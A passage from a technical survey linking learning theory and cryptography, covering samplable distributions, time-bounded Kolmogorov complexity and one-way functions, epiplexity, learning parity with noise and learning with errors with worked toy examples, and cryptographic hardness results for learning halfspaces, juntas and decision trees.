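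Hirahara and Nanashima asked in 2023 whether the absence of auxiliary-input one-way functions is equivalent to the versions of query learning, agnostic learning and distribution learning that must handle every samplable source. Xiao's 2009 oracle rules out a relativizing proof that the absence of these functions implies query learning. It is still open whether query learning implies agnostic learning, or whether agnostic learning implies distribution learning.

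### Inputs that nobody can sample

In all five tasks, an efficient program produces the inputs. Valiant's original definition doesn't require this, so a learner must succeed even on distributions that no efficient program can sample from. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) proved in *Samplability makes learning easier* that requiring success only on distributions that can be sampled efficiently can reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial.

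The construction starts with a random set H of about 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ n-bit strings. The class consists of every function that is 0 outside H and takes arbitrary values inside it. If the inputs are spread evenly over H, the label of one member gives no information about the others' labels, so the learner needs exponentially many examples. For n = 100, H has about 10¹⁵ members.

A small sampler can have a few members of H built in, but it puts little probability on the rest. For any fixed sampler, at most k outputs have probability at least 1/k. With those set aside, the chance that a random H contains at least ε of the remaining probability is at most e^(−εk/6). There are only s^(O(n+s)) samplers with s gates, so if k is about (s log s)/ε, some H contains less than ε of the remaining probability for every one of them. The learner memorises the examples it sees and answers 0 on every other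 input. Up to a constant factor, (s log s)/ε² examples are enough.

Most functions in this class have no small circuits. To get a similar result for small circuits, Blanc and colleagues need a set H whose members are easy to recognise but hard to sample, and they use a pseudorandom function inside H. If one-way functions and such sets exist, the resulting class is efficiently learnable on samplable inputs but not on all inputs. Nobody has proved that such sets exist, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP, but they exist relative to a random oracle.

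In 2010, Xiao had already constructed an oracle relative to which distribution learning is easy, and therefore so is agnostic learning on samplable inputs. Relative to the same oracle, some efficiently computable function is hard to learn on an unsamplable distribution. But Blanc and colleagues point out that one-way functions don't exist relative to Xiao's oracle, so we can infer little from it about a world with secure cryptography. Their own result avoids this problem because it uses a random oracle, relative to which one-way functions do exist.

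Samplability helps only with some classes, because pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs.

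## Is finding short descriptions of data the same problem as learning?

In several settings, finding short descriptions of data is the same problem as learning. We can use any good predictor to compress data, and we can turn a test that recognises compressible strings into a learner. Compression is also tied to cryptography, because one-way functions exist if and only if no efficient algorithm can compute, for nearly all random strings, the length of the shortest program that quickly prints the string.

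### Short descriptions that nobody can find

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Switching to another computer or programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, but most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

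No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a fixed polynomial. We can compute Kᵗ(x) by running every short program for t(n) steps, but this takes exponential time. Soviet mathematicians were asking in the 1960s whether such a brute-force search is necessary.

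Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches 128 bits to a million. Each output has a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's code, from which it can be computed quickly. But no efficient algorithm can find this description from the output. An efficient algorithm that shortened even 1% of the outputs by more than 20 bits would distinguish them from random strings, almost none of which can be shortened that much.

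### The theorem of Liu and Pass

Kᵗ is mildly hard on average if there is a constant c such that, for all large n, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a 1/nᶜ fraction of n-bit strings x. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass proved that, for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. Levin had previously constructed an artificial function that is one-way if any function is, whereas researchers had studied Kᵗ for decades for other reasons.

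Kᵗ is easy to approximate for random strings of length n, because it is almost always close to n. The hard part is recognising the few strings that are slightly compressible. An efficient algorithm that approximated Kᵗ to within O(log n) bits even slightly more often than always answering n does would break every one-way function.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, let f take a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Given an inverter for f, we can look for Kᵗ(z) by trying to invert f on (1, z), (2, z) and so on, and taking the first ℓ for which the inverter succeeds.

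The inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, and the outputs of random programs are not uniformly distributed. But the shortest program for any n-bit string z has length w at most n plus a constant. So f outputs (w, z) with probability at least about 2⁻ʷ/n, which is at least 2⁻ⁿ/n up to a constant factor. If our answer is wrong for a share δ of all strings, the inverter fails with probability at least about δ/n. A sufficiently reliable inverter would therefore make δ too small for Kᵗ to be mildly hard. So every efficient inverter fails noticeably often, and Yao's method of computing f on many independent inputs at once gives a fully one-way function.

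For the other direction, an algorithm that computes Kᵗ for all but a small share of strings may not let us break every generator by checking whether Kᵗ is low. The outputs of a generator that stretches 128 bits to a million are so rare among all million-bit strings that the algorithm could be wrong on every one of them.

Liu and Pass instead use a generator whose output is only O(log n) bits longer than its seed and which loses at most O(log n) bits of the seed's entropy. For a noticeable share of seeds, each output is at most polynomially more likely than under the uniform distribution, so the algorithm fails on these outputs at most polynomially more often than on random strings. If its failure rate on random strings is low enough, the algorithm breaks the generator. Liu and Pass show how to build suitable generators from one-way functions.

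### Other measures and other sources

Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 proposition concerned Qᵗ(x), the probability that a random program prints x, which is closely related to Kᵗ. One-way functions exist if and only if Qᵗ(x) is hard to estimate for data from some efficient source. Liu and Pass used uniformly random strings as the data and considered the exact length of the shortest program. They note that universal extrapolation might give another proof that hardness of Kᵗ implies one-way functions, but only if Kᵗ is hard even to approximate.

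Later results allow any efficiently samplable distribution, so finding one on which the measure is hard to compute is enough to construct a one-way function. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam proved this for K in 2022, and Liu and Pass in 2023 for a time-bounded measure in which the compressor and decompressor share random bits. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) removed the need for shared randomness. Its measure is the length of the shortest randomised program that quickly prints x with probability at least 2/3.

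Hirahara and colleagues also proved that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces pairs of strings for which, under a time limit, the order in which we describe them matters noticeably often. Without a time limit, the order has almost no effect on the total length of the description, but with one it can. For example, if we describe two large primes first, describing their product adds almost nothing to the length, because a short program can multiply them. If we describe the product first, the primes add extra length unless a short, fast program can factor it.

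### From predictions to codes and back

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. We start with the interval from 0 to 1. For each bit of the data, we split the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1, and keep the left part if the bit is 0 and the right part if it is 1.

The toy random number generator from earlier has eight equally likely starting numbers. Starting from 3, its output is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1:

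| Next bit | Its predicted probability | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 to 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 to 3/8 |

The binary fractions that begin 0.010 are exactly those from 1/4 up to 3/8, so the code is 010. After three bits of output, only one of the generator's seeds fits, so the interval stops shrinking. Even a million bits of output would have the same three-bit code, which is as long as the seed.

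In general, the width of the final interval is the probability p that the predictor assigns to the whole string, and the code has about log₂(1/p) bits. The decoder runs the same predictor and checks at each step which part of the interval contains the code. If the generator is secure, no efficient predictor can guess each next bit with probability noticeably above ½, so the code for a million bits of output is about a million bits long.

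Poor predictions make the code longer but don't cause decoding errors, as long as the encoder and decoder compute the same predictions. A randomised predictor may give slightly different estimates each time, so Hirahara and colleagues shift each estimate by a small random amount and round it to a coarse grid. Separate runs then almost always agree, and the only addition to the code is a short description of the shift.

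Conversely, code lengths can be turned into predictions. If a compressor needs 1,000 bits for a text followed by a 0 and 1,002 bits for the same text followed by a 1, we can treat the 0 as four times as likely and give it a probability of 80%. These predictions are only as good as the compressor. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another. A short program prints them, but LZ78, a classic general-purpose compression method, doesn't shorten the sequence in the long run.

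### Turning a test into a learner

A test that recognises compressible data can be enough for learning, even without a full compressor. Suppose we have 10,000 labelled examples. If a circuit with a 2,000-bit description produces the labels, the labels add only about 2,000 bits to the description of the inputs, whereas random labels add about 10,000 bits. We can turn a test that separates these two cases into a weak predictor by replacing correct labels with random ones one at a time, and then use boosting to get a strong predictor.

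In 2020, Ilango, Loff and Oliveira showed that, when inputs are uniformly random, an efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from random examples if and only if an efficient test can distinguish the labels of every small circuit from random labels.

Another kind of test examines a function's entire truth table, which lists its values on all 2ⁿ inputs. A small circuit for the function is a compressed form of this table. Some proofs show that certain functions have no small circuits of a given type. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that many of these proofs contain an efficient test that rejects the table of every function with such a circuit and accepts at least half of all tables. They called proofs with such a test natural. The test in a natural proof for general circuits would break every pseudorandom generator.

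In 2016, Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova turned these tests into learners. Let f be the unknown target. Their method uses a generator designed by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson, which takes a seed z of about n² bits and m sets of n positions in z. Any two sets share at most log₂ m positions. Each set picks out an n-bit string from z, and the generator outputs the value of f on each of these m strings. If f has a small circuit, so does this list of values, read as a truth table. The test therefore distinguishes the list from a random one, which yields a way to predict some entry from the entries before it.

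To label an input x, the learner writes x into the positions of z given by that entry's set and fills the rest with random bits chosen in advance. Every other string depends on at most log₂ m bits of x, so it has at most m possible values. With m = 1,024, that makes at most about a million strings, and the learner gets all their labels beforehand through membership queries. It can then use the predictor to guess f(x) slightly better than chance, and boosting improves the accuracy.

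This gives a learner for circuits with a constant number of layers, built from AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a fixed prime. The learner requires no unproven assumption, because Razborov and Roman Smolensky's 1987 results supply the natural proof. It works on uniformly random inputs and takes 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c, which is slightly more than polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues report that no other technique is known for this class. Whether a learner could do without queries, even with much more time, is still open.

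### Speeding up a slow learner

In 2017, Oliveira and Santhanam showed that a learner for small circuits yields a test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. Given a truth table, the test runs the learner and answers its queries from the table. It rejects the table if the learner's hypothesis agrees with it on noticeably more than half of the inputs. This rejects functions with small circuits but accepts almost all random tables, because there are too few small hypotheses to approximate more than a tiny fraction of all tables. The learner can be very slow, as long as it is faster than 2ⁿ steps by more than any polynomial factor in n.

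Converting such a learner into a test and back into a learner makes it much faster. Learning a function of n bits requires only a test for functions of m bits, where m is a small power of n, so the total time is about 2^(O(m)). If the original learner handles circuits of every polynomial size, for every ε > 0 there is a learner that takes O(2^(n^ε)) steps. With n = 10,000 and ε = ½, the exponent falls from nearly 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants.

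The speedup is possible because the original learner can handle functions that are more complicated, relative to their input length, than the function we want to learn. The method requires membership queries and uniformly random inputs, and the class must include constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Nobody knows a similar speedup for learning from random examples.

### Would compression solve NP problems?

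Estimating Kᵗ for every string would be more powerful than computing it for most random strings. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can estimate Kᵗ for every string to within O(log n) bits, with some slack in the time limit. They also explain that all five learning paradises follow from the existence of such an algorithm.

The main open question is whether the converse holds, that is, whether estimating Kᵗ efficiently would make NP easy on average. It is also open whether an efficient algorithm for computing Kᵗ exactly would imply P = NP. Positive answers would mean that compression is enough to solve many planning and optimisation problems, as well as to make predictions.

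### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Kᵗ treats the output of a secure generator as simple, even though nobody without the seed can make use of its short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on the observer's computing power. For a random variable X, such as an entire dataset, they consider every program P that can both sample from a distribution and compute its probabilities within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimises

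|P| + E[ log₂(1/P(X)) ],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of X, which measures learnable structure. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

A sequence of n coin flips has a small constant epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of about n. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, nearly the same is true of the output of a secure generator that stretches k bits to n. The output's ordinary entropy is only k, so a deterministic program has increased the apparent randomness from k bits to about n. They also prove that if f is a one-way permutation, predicting f(x) and then x leaves more time-bounded entropy than predicting x and then f(x).

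Cryptographic assumptions have so far revealed much less about structure. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some n-bit variables grows at least in proportion to log n. That guarantees only about 20 bits of structure in a million bits of data, up to a constant factor. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is far slower than what they see in some natural data.

Searching over all programs is infeasible, so in practice epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is large if the network keeps improving for a long time, and small if it learns everything quickly or learns nothing. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and measures how many bits are needed to specify that data, which takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate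 is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 binary cells after 48 steps. At each step, a fixed rule computed every cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks quickly learned rule 15, so its data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the data had substantial amounts of both.

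Another experiment used chess games. Working out the final board from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is harder. Networks trained with the board first had a higher final loss but extracted more structure. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics in either order.

Finzi and colleagues also found that higher epiplexity was associated with better performance on tasks unlike the training data, although it doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures is useful for any particular task. Epiplexity is defined over every program within the time limit, but the measurements cover only what trained networks find, so if training misses a simple rule, the estimate counts the rule's output as noise.

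## How can noisy linear equations be both a learning task and a cipher?

Parity functions, unlike pseudorandom functions, are easy to learn from correct labels, but no known efficient algorithm can learn them once a small random share of the labels is flipped. The same noisy labels can hide a message, and an algorithm that could learn the parity function despite the noise could decrypt the message.

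### Four equations and one wrong label

We can write the secret subset that defines a parity function as a string s of n bits, with ones at the positions in the subset. The label of an input x is then

⟨x, s⟩ = x₁s₁ + … + xₙsₙ modulo 2.

Each labelled example is therefore a linear equation in the bits of s. Suppose a learner of a four-bit parity sees these examples:

- 1100 with label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
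- 0110 with label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 0011 with label 0, so s₃ + s₄ = 0
- 1101 with label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0

Gaussian elimination adds equations to cancel unknowns. Adding the first and last equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₄ = 1. The third equation then gives s₃ = 1, the second gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret is 1011. For an n-bit secret, slightly more than n random examples and about n³ steps are enough.

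Now suppose that the third label is wrong. The same steps give 0101, which is wrong in three of its four bits.

In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong independently with some probability η below ½. If we add k of these equations, the resulting label is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵏ.

If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average is 1 − 2η, where η is the probability that a label is wrong. Adding k labels multiplies their signs. Because the signs are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, (1 − 2η)ᵏ. This is the bias, the probability that the sum is right minus the probability that it is wrong.

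With η = 0.1, adding 20 equations leaves a bias of about 1.2%, so the sum is correct about 50.6% of the time. For a 1,000-bit secret, elimination typically adds about 500 equations to isolate one bit. The bias is then about 10⁻⁴⁸, and we would have to repeat the procedure about 10⁹⁷ times to detect it.

The examples still contain enough information to identify the secret. Given a constant multiple of n examples, the true secret almost certainly fits more of them than any other secret does, but there are 2ⁿ secrets to try.

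Only the noise makes this problem hard, and a learner that can make membership queries can average it out. The learner asks for the labels of a random x and of x with its first bit flipped, then adds them modulo 2. If η = 0.1, the sum equals s₁ with probability 82%, so a majority vote over many such pairs recovers s₁. The learner can recover the other bits the same way. LPN is therefore hard only for learners that can't choose their inputs, unlike a pseudorandom function, which is hard to learn even with queries.

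### Adding fewer equations

Another approach is to pick n equations at random, solve them as if they were all correct, and check the answer on the remaining examples. With 1,000 bits and η = 0.1, each attempt succeeds with probability about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a faster method for constant noise rates. It uses a huge number of examples to isolate each bit of the secret with far fewer additions. Take a 100-bit secret and split every input into four blocks of 25 bits:

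1. Collect 4 × 2²⁵ examples, or about 134 million.
2. Group them by their last block. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others, and discard it. The last block is now zero in every remaining example, and at most 2²⁵ examples are lost.
3. Do the same for the third block and then for the second.
4. Look for the input 100…0 among the 34 million or so that remain. Its label is a guess at s₁.

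The input 100…0 turns up about 63% of the time, because only 2²⁵ inputs are possible at this point. Its label is the sum of eight original labels, so with η = 0.1 it is correct 58% of the time. Ordinary elimination would add about 50 labels, and the resulting label would be correct 50.0007% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new examples makes the guess reliable.

In general, with a blocks of b bits each, the method needs about a·2ᵇ examples per attempt and adds together 2^(a−1) labels. Using more blocks makes each one shorter, which reduces the number of examples needed but greatly increases the noise. Setting a = ½ log₂ n keeps the number of labels added together below √n. The blocks then have 2n/log₂ n bits, and the total running time is 2^(O(n/log n)). This improvement on 2ⁿ was enough to give the first efficient noise-tolerant learner for a class that no efficient statistical-query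 method can learn.

Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, list the best known running times, which depend on how many examples are available:

| Method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Guess n correct equations | O(n) | 2^(O(ηn)) |
| Vadim Lyubashevsky's method (2005) | n^(1+ε) | 2^(O(n/log log n)) |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method | 2^(O(n/log n)) | 2^(O(n/log n)) |

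Lyubashevsky's method makes the extra examples by combining the ones it has. The last two rows are for a constant noise rate. At low noise, guessing is faster than the methods in those rows. For example, with η = 1/√n, guessing takes 2^(O(√n)) steps.

### Encrypting one bit

To use LPN as a cipher, Alice and Bob share the secret s. To send a bit μ, Alice draws 101 random strings a and sends each with the noisy label ⟨a, s⟩ + e + μ, where e is 1 with probability η = 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Bob subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from each label. This leaves him with 101 copies of μ, about ten of them flipped, and he takes the majority.

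If Eve knows some of the earlier messages, she can subtract them from the labels to get ordinary LPN examples. If a learner trained on these examples could predict ⟨a, s⟩ for new strings with 60% accuracy, she could subtract its predictions from Alice's labels and take the majority, as Bob does. She would then read each new bit correctly about 95% of the time.

Public-key encryption is easier with a larger modulus. Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, an updated version of a 2005 paper, generalises LPN to learning with errors (LWE). The secret s is now a list of n integers modulo a prime q, and each example consists of random coefficients a and the number

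b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q,

where e is a random error that is small compared with q. If q were 2, this would be LPN. Modulo 2, an error can only flip the label completely, but with a large modulus we can add many equations before the total error matters.

Take the tiny modulus q = 41 and the secret s = (7, 12). The public key is a list of noisy equations:

- 5s₁ + 20s₂ ≈ 30
- 13s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 17
- 2s₁ + 31s₂ ≈ 16

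Each right-hand side is off by one. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds a random subset of the equations. Adding the first two gives 18s₁ + 24s₂ ≈ 6, since 47 is 6 modulo 41. To send a 0, the sender publishes this equation as it is. To send a 1, the sender first adds 20, about half the modulus, to the right-hand side, and so publishes the coefficients 18 and 24 with the number 26. The receiver, who knows s, computes that 18 × 7 + 24 × 12 is 4 modulo 41. The difference 26 − 4 = 22 is closer to 20 than to 0 modulo 41, so the bit is 1.

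In the real system, q is between n² and 2n², and the key contains slightly more than (n + 1)·log₂ q equations. The argument for its security starts with a fake key, in which random numbers replace the right-hand sides of the equations. Because there are far more subsets of equations than possible ciphertexts, the sum of a random subset is almost uniformly distributed, and adding 20 (or q/2 in general) makes no noticeable difference to that distribution. Even an attacker with unlimited time therefore can't read a message encrypted with the fake key. So an attacker who can read messages encrypted with the real key can tell LWE equations from random ones.

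That ability is enough to find s. We first guess that s₁ = g. For each equation, we pick a random number r, add it to the first coefficient, and add r·g to the right-hand side. If the guess is right, the results are still valid LWE equations. If it is wrong, their right-hand sides become uniformly random. The test tells us whether the guess is right, so we need at most q guesses for each number in the secret. The test can even be one that works for only a small share of secrets, because we can add ⟨a, t⟩ to each right-hand side for a random t, which changes the secret from s to the random value s + t.

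With LPN, adding half of the public equations together would destroy the message. Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 public-key system adds only about √n equations and uses a noise rate of about 1/√n, so a constant bias survives in the sum. There are too few sums of √n equations for them to be close to uniform, so the security of this step also depends on LPN.

### LWE and the hardest lattices

A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of n given vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector seems to be very hard in high dimensions, even approximately. Regev proved that if the typical error in LWE is larger than 2√n, an efficient algorithm for solving random LWE equations would give an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice, even the hardest ones. For the encryption system above, the approximation is within a factor of about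 n^1.5.

The proof uses the dual lattice, which contains the points whose inner product with every vector in the lattice is an integer. Given an LWE solver, it finds short lattice vectors as follows:

1. Draw many lattice vectors from a very wide bell-shaped distribution, which is easy.
2. Use these vectors and the LWE solver to build a procedure that takes any point close to the dual lattice and finds the nearest dual vector. Each lattice vector gives a linear equation modulo q for the coordinates of that dual vector. The equation has a small error because the point isn't exactly on the dual lattice.
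3. Use this procedure in a quantum computation that produces new lattice vectors from a distribution less than half as wide.
4. Repeat until the vectors are short.

The third step uses a quantum computer because Regev saw no use for the procedure on an ordinary one. The only way he could see to produce a point close to the dual lattice classically was to take a dual vector and shift it slightly, and the procedure would then return the vector he started with. A quantum computer can use the procedure to erase that vector from its memory reversibly, which the computation requires. Chris Peikert later found a classical proof, but it needs an exponentially large modulus. In 2013, Zvika Brakerski and colleagues extended classical hardness to moduli of polynomial size.

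### Weaker support for LPN

Regev's theorem requires a modulus above 2√n, so it doesn't cover LPN. Regev remarked that the failure to prove hardness for small moduli might even be a sign that these problems are easier than people believe.

To prove a similar theorem for LPN, we would have to turn an arbitrary system of noisy equations modulo 2 into a random one. The natural method is to add together random groups of equations. In 2019 Brakerski, Lyubashevsky, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Daniel Wichs showed that groups of about n/log n equations are large enough to make the new coefficients almost uniform. Smaller groups can't do this, because there are too few of them. But by the bias formula, adding this many equations leaves a usable bias only if the original noise rate is at most about (log n)²/n, and the original problem is already easy at a rate of log n/n. The noise rate in the new equations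 is also very close to ½, far above the 1/√n that Alekhnovich's system needs.

Aggarwal and colleagues (the June 2026 paper) use much smaller groups, of n^β equations for a constant β below 1, and require only that efficient algorithms can't tell the new coefficients from random ones. Suppose we have an LPN solver and an arbitrary system of equations. If the new coefficients look random, the solver also works on the new equations, and this solves the original system. If they don't, the solver's failure gives a test that tells them from random ones. This test breaks a related problem about the dual code, which is the set of bit strings that pick out equations whose coefficients cancel. So for any constant α between 0 and 1, LPN with noise rate n^(−α) is hard if no pair of efficient algorithms can, for every system of equations, either solve the system or break the related dual-code problem.

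This is the first worst-case argument to reach the noise rate that Alekhnovich's encryption needs, but it rests on a new assumption that Aggarwal and colleagues call non-standard. The protection it gives is also limited, because the known algorithms for the two tasks take about exp(n^(1−α−β)) and exp(n^β) steps, and an attacker needs only the faster one. With α = ½, the best choice is β = ¼, which gives an attack of about exp(n^¼) steps. The best known attack on LPN itself at this noise rate takes 2^(O(√n)) steps.

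Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, prove less than a worst-case theorem, but they need no new assumption. They show how to turn a solver for a small share ε of random LPN instances into one for all but a share δ of smaller instances. The secret length and the noise rate both shrink by a factor k, proportional to (1/δ)·log(1/ε). For example, with ε = 1% and δ = 10%, k is about 46, ignoring constants. A solver for 1% of instances with 46,000-bit secrets would then give a solver for 90% of instances with 1,000-bit secrets and about 1/46 of the noise rate.

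The method merges k small instances into a large one by writing their inputs side by side and adding their labels. The secret of the large instance is the k small secrets in a row, and the bias formula gives its noise. To solve a given small instance, we put it in a random position, fill the other positions with instances we generate ourselves, run the solver and check the answer. If it fails, we try again with new instances. A framework by Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu shows that, for most small instances, the merged instance is often enough among the 1% that the solver can solve. Some small instances may remain unsolved however often we repeat this, so the result covers only typical instances.

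### How small the errors can be

The hardness of LWE depends on the size of its errors. If every error is 0 or 1, each equation implies that

(b − ⟨a, s⟩)(b − ⟨a, s⟩ − 1) = 0 modulo q,

which has no error at all. It contains products such as s₁s₂, but we can treat each product as a separate unknown. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed that, for random errors of this kind, a constant times n² equations are then enough to find the secret in polynomial time by linear algebra.

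A public key contains far fewer equations than that. In October 2026, Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, gave an algorithm that needs only slightly more than n equations and takes

2^((½ + o(1))·n/ln ln q)

steps, for moduli that grow polynomially with n. It resembles Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method, but it multiplies the equations by small random numbers before adding them, and keeps combinations whose coefficients are small instead of zero. In the end, the right-hand sides of these combinations cluster slightly if the data come from LWE, and spread evenly if they are random.

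Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed a similar running time in 2015, but their proof had a gap. Reusing a few equations in many combinations makes them depend on each other, and later authors could repair the proof only by allowing about n log n equations. Lin and Vasudevan bound the effect of this dependence directly.

The speedup is slight for realistic sizes. With q equal to a million, ln ln q is about 2.6, so the exponent is roughly n/5. The algorithm also requires errors smaller than any fixed power of n, while Regev's theorem requires errors above 2√n. The algorithm therefore doesn't apply to the version of LWE whose hardness is based on lattice problems.

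### From decryption to halfspaces

Kearns and Valiant's argument that RSA decryption is hard to learn works for any secure public-key cipher. Decryption in ciphers based on learning with errors (LWE) is little more than a weighted sum, so by the same argument, classes of functions that look much simpler than RSA decryption are also hard to learn.

One of these is the class of intersections of halfspaces. Linear programming can learn a single halfspace efficiently from correct labels. An intersection of several outputs 1 only if all of them do. Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, considered Regev's decryption without the final reduction modulo q. The receiver computes an ordinary weighted sum S of the ciphertext's bits, and the decrypted bit alternates between 0 and 1 as S increases. It changes about every q/2 units, over a range of at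 most about qn·log q. To recognise a 1, it is enough to rule out each interval where the bit is 0. One inequality does this for an interval with midpoint c and half-width w:

(S − c)² > w².

Decryption is therefore an AND of about n log q quadratic inequalities. If we add the product of every pair of input bits to each example, these inequalities become linear, and each defines a halfspace. Padding the examples with extra bits makes the number of halfspaces small compared with the input length. So if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of N^ε halfspaces on N bits, for any constant ε > 0.

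Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, reduced the number of halfspaces much further by assuming more. If even quantum algorithms need more than 2^(o(n)) steps for the lattice problems, then learning an intersection of k halfspaces in N dimensions can't take only

N^(o(k/(log k + log log N)))

steps. This rules out polynomial time as soon as k grows faster than log log N. For two halfspaces, nobody has found an efficient improper learner or given evidence that there is none.

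A single halfspace becomes hard to learn if the learner has to be agnostic. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved this even for inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. Getting within ε of the best halfspace in d dimensions takes at least about d^(1/ε^(2−β)) time for any β > 0, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. Ignoring those factors, the exponent for ε = 0.1 approaches 100 as β approaches 0. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends strong hardness results of this kind to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming that LWE is hard for subexponential-time algorithms.

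These results depend on comparing the learner with the best halfspace. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) shows that the task becomes much easier if the learner only has to match how well a halfspace does when a little random noise is added to its inputs.

### From decryption to juntas and decision trees

A κ-junta is a function of N bits that depends on only κ of them. A learner can try every set of κ positions and check whether the labels are consistent with some function of those bits, which takes N^(O(κ)) steps. If 20 of a million bits are relevant, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets to try. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that no method can be much faster if LWE is hard enough.

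The proof turns a junta learner into a test that distinguishes LWE equations from random ones. The test treats the given equations as a public key, encrypts random bits with them, and labels each ciphertext with its bit. Decryption predicts these labels perfectly, but it isn't a junta yet because it depends on the whole ciphertext.

To fix this, Vardi adds tables to each example. In the toy system, the ciphertext was (18, 24) with the number 26. One table lists 18g modulo 41 for every g from 0 to 40, and another does the same for 24g. Anyone can compute these tables without the secret. Decrypting with the secret (7, 12) then only requires reading entry 7 of the first table, which is 3, and entry 12 of the second, which is 1. Their sum is 4, and 26 − 4 = 22 again means the bit is 1. The positions of these entries depend only on the secret, so they are the same in every example.

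For longer secrets, each table covers a block of the secret. If there are J blocks, decryption reads only J entries, but each table needs q^(n/J) entries to cover all possible values of a block. With q = n² and J = 20·log₂ n, each table has 2^(n/10) entries. Decryption tolerates small errors because it only has to decide whether the result is closer to 0 or to q/2. Each entry can therefore be rounded to about log J bits, and decryption becomes a junta on about J·log J bits.

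The test now runs the junta learner on these examples, encrypts one more random bit, and checks whether the learner's hypothesis predicts that bit from the ciphertext. If the given equations come from LWE, a junta fits all the labels, so the hypothesis is usually right. If the equations are random, the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit, so the hypothesis is right about half the time.

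The examples are so long that even a polynomial-time learner takes time exponential in a small multiple of n. Slightly larger values of J reduce the time to 2^(o(n)), so the proof must assume that no algorithm breaks LWE in 2^(o(n)) steps. Lin and Vasudevan's algorithm is that fast, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because the errors here are of order √n.

Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn κ-juntas if κ grows faster than log log N · log log log N. For κ up to about log N, learning can't take only

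N^(o(κ/(log κ · log log N)))

steps, under mild conditions on how κ grows. A decision tree, which asks about one input bit at a time, can represent any κ-junta with at most 2^κ leaves. Learning trees with N leaves therefore takes more than N^(o(log N/(log log N)²)) steps, and the best known algorithm, from 1989, takes N^(O(log N)). If we assume only that breaking LWE takes more than 2^(O(n^(2/3))) steps, polynomial-time learning is still impossible for juntas on about √(log N)·(log log N)² bits.

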